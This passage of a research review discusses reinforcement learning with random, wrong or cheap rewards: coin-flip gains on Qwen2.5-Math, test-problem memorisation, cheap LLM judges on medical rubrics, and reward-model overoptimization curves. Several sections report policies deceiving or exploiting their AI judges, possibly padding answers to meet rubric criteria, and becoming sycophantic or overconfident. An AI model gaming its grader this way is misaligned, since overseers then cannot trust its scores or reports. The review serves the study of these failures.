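| Matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
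| Matches a common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Wins a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Contains a box for the final answer, whatever is in it | +13.8 |

The run that rewarded wrong answers changed the prompts as well as the grader. It used only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so its prompts were fewer and probably harder. The coin-flip run used the full set of prompts and rewarded answers at random, regardless of their content, yet it achieved almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards.

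For other models, by contrast, the grader clearly mattered. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with true rewards. Random and wrong rewards almost never helped the Llama models and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the observed gain.

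A prompt could have a similar effect without any training. When the researchers made every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python", the model's accuracy rose to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with the default one.

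The starting model also determined whether training made code more or less common. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was right less often with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Training with true rewards made it write code less often. The covariance rule predicts this difference between the models, since the other model was right more often when it wrote code.

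### How random rewards can change a policy

Under the same rule, coin-flip rewards should have no effect, because a random reward has zero covariance with every trait. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the cap that GRPO places on each change. Once a word has become about 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote the answer, GRPO ignores further rewards for it but still applies penalties. Once it has become 20% less likely, GRPO ignores penalties but still applies rewards.

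For a word with a probability of 0.5, these two corrections roughly balance. But a word with a probability of 0.85 can't become 20% more likely, since that would give it a probability of 1.02. Only the upward correction can act on it, so training tends to strengthen what the model already does with high probability. In runs without the cap, random rewards no longer raised accuracy consistently, and it rose or fell by chance.

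*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It argues that the bias from the cap is too small to explain the gains and that random rewards do less harm to strong models because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and caps.

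If the training algorithm can strengthen a model's existing habits on its own, a rise in overconfidence after training doesn't show that the grader rewarded it. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding runs with uninformative rewards as a control. Such runs would also be useful in studies of sycophancy and calibration, especially those that only compare a model before and after training.

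### The objection that the test problems had leaked

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the same Qwen model completed none exactly.

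On this view, random rewards made it easier for Qwen to recall answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines why, if so, the model didn't score well from the start. The prompt may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, that the reported gains are measured from baselines that understate the original model's ability.

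To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with true rewards. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined its performance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's accuracy either, because the true reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, while the random one was always 0 or 1.

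In the original experiments, true rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, while other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random rewards also barely improved the newer Qwen model that Agnihotri and Kapoor trained. Large gains from random rewards seem to require a particular model and, often, a test that the model may have seen in training.

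### The same rewards for two starting models

But leakage doesn't explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2-7B. One version came from the end of the main pre-training stage, and the other had received a little more training on selected, higher-quality text, a stage called mid-training. The researchers collected answers from each version, assigned them random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times.

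| Source of the answers | Version being trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

This is the reverse of a grader swap, because the rewards stay fixed and the starting model changes. It is strong evidence that the starting model matters, but the best results are misleading. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. The comparison with answers from the later version is more convincing because its average doesn't depend as much on one lucky run.

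The instruction in the prompt also mattered. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Their results across many versions of the model also limit how far the sceptical position applies. True rewards achieved little on versions from early in pre-training. On later versions, true rewards worked well but random ones did not. Some runs with random rewards improved greatly, but only on versions from mid-training onwards. The starting model therefore affects how much the grader matters, and at one stage most of the improvement depends on a correct grader.

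### Cheap and expensive judges on rubric tasks

A more practical version of the sceptical case accepts that rewards must carry information but doubts that they have to be very accurate. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward for medical answers is

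(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters using 12 different judges. Three expensive models from different developers (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the finished policies. The researchers also used F1 scores to measure how well each training judge agreed with these three reference models. A judge's F1 score is high only if it marks as met most of the criteria that the reference model considers met, and few others.

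The table shows some of the results on difficult medical questions from HealthBench.

| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
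| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Training with most judges produced similar 8-billion-parameter policies, despite large differences in the judges' agreement. Gemma 4 26B did as well as any, and grading 1,000 tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma scored about one point below those trained with the best judge in each test. But the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

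As a judge, LFM2 24B was right about only 52% of criteria on these questions, close to guessing, but the largest policy still improved when trained with it. This improvement resembles the gains from random rewards. The same judge caused the smallest policy to collapse, with its answers shrinking from about 800 tokens to one. Qwen3 8B as a judge also produced very poor policies despite fairly good agreement, and the researchers could not identify why.

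The claim that the starting model and training set-up matter more than the grader is weaker for small models. On the full mix of easy and hard medical questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.29 without training. Training raised that score with only three of the 11 graders that had completed runs and lowered it with seven, so whether training helped this model depended on the grader.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat runs under controlled conditions to measure the effect of chance, did not train with any of the three expensive judges, and did not test for reward hacking. On the legal and financial questions, average answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. The added length may reflect useful detail, or the policies may have learned that longer answers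 meet more criteria.

### Why other AI judges failed

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose policies learned to deceive their judges. The length of training may explain much of the difference. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on medical questions and scored the legal and financial policies after about 50. Liu and colleagues' policies needed several hundred steps to develop their deceptive strategy, and the policy trained with the weaker judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* was still improving on HealthBench at step 100. The comparison is rough because the number of answers per step differs between studies, but the cheap judges might have failed if training had continued.

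The tasks also differ. A judge that decides whether an answer recommends a particular test is harder to mislead than one that gives an essay an overall score from 0 to 9. Rubrics are not a complete defence, however, since policies exploited Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge even when it was given them.

Final scoring also differed. Liu and colleagues used the model that had taught their training judges. Three scorers from different developers are less likely to share a weakness with the training judge, although they can still have common biases, such as a preference for long answers. Two experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's medical verdicts and found no errors, but nobody checked whether the trained policies' answers misled people.

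### Behaviour that accuracy scores miss

The coin-flip and cheap-judge studies measure performance, but two graders can produce equally accurate policies that behave very differently. For example, Damani and colleagues' RLVR and RLCR policies were almost equally accurate on HotpotQA, but only the RLCR policy was well calibrated. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the grader hardly mattered.

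Even in the coin-flip experiment, true and random rewards had similar effects on accuracy for partly different reasons. After 150 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 47% of its answers with true rewards and 82% with random ones. True rewards also made code more common at first, but the model then got better at solving problems in words and used code less.

Evidence about performance therefore can't settle whether graders make models sycophantic, persuasively misleading or overconfident, but it does show that researchers should rule out other causes first. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the shortened stories were a fault in the training set-up that looked like an effect of the grader.

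### Choosing when to compare two runs

The result of a grader swap can also depend on when researchers compare the policies. After 150 steps, random rewards had given Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 54% of the gain from true rewards. This rose to about 74% after 300 steps, because the run with true rewards had almost stopped improving while the run with random rewards was still improving.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how results change over a run. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and trained policies against those. The gold reward first rose and then fell, closely following

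R(d) = d · (α − β · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and is back at zero by 7.4.

In their experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies trained against them could move further before getting worse and reached a higher peak. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance. This counts against the sceptical position, though only two policy sizes were tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without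 a separate reward model. The gold reward in the original experiments was a model's score, so the curve doesn't include errors that people fail to notice.

The following figures are invented to show how the point of comparison can change the conclusion. Researchers train the same starting model separately with two graders and measure sycophancy at three points in each run.

| Grader | Steps | Accuracy | KL divergence from start | Sycophancy |
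|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 52% | 4 | 20% |
| A | 200 | 56% | 8 | 24% |
| A | 400 | 60% | 16 | 32% |
| B | 100 | 60% | 8 | 24% |
| B | 200 | 64% | 16 | 32% |
| B | 400 | 63% | 32 | 40% |

Three correct comparisons of the policies give different results because each holds something different equal. After 200 steps, the policy trained with grader B is more sycophantic (32% against 24%). At an equal accuracy of 60%, the policy trained with grader A is more sycophantic, also by 8 percentage points. At an equal distance from the starting model, the two policies are equally sycophantic.

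Comparing at equal steps shows what a developer gets from a fixed amount of training. Comparing at equal accuracy shows how sycophantic a model is at a given level of ability, which matters most to someone choosing between two finished models. Comparing at equal distance helps show whether a grader specifically encourages sycophancy or just changes the model faster.

Distance is an imperfect measure, however, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour. They found that best-of-N sampling needs much less KL divergence than reinforcement learning to achieve the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different algorithms. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against training reward, but this kind of plot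 doesn't work for most grader swaps because each grader has its own scale. Researchers can measure and publish accuracy, distance and the behaviour of interest at several checkpoints to avoid relying on a single point.
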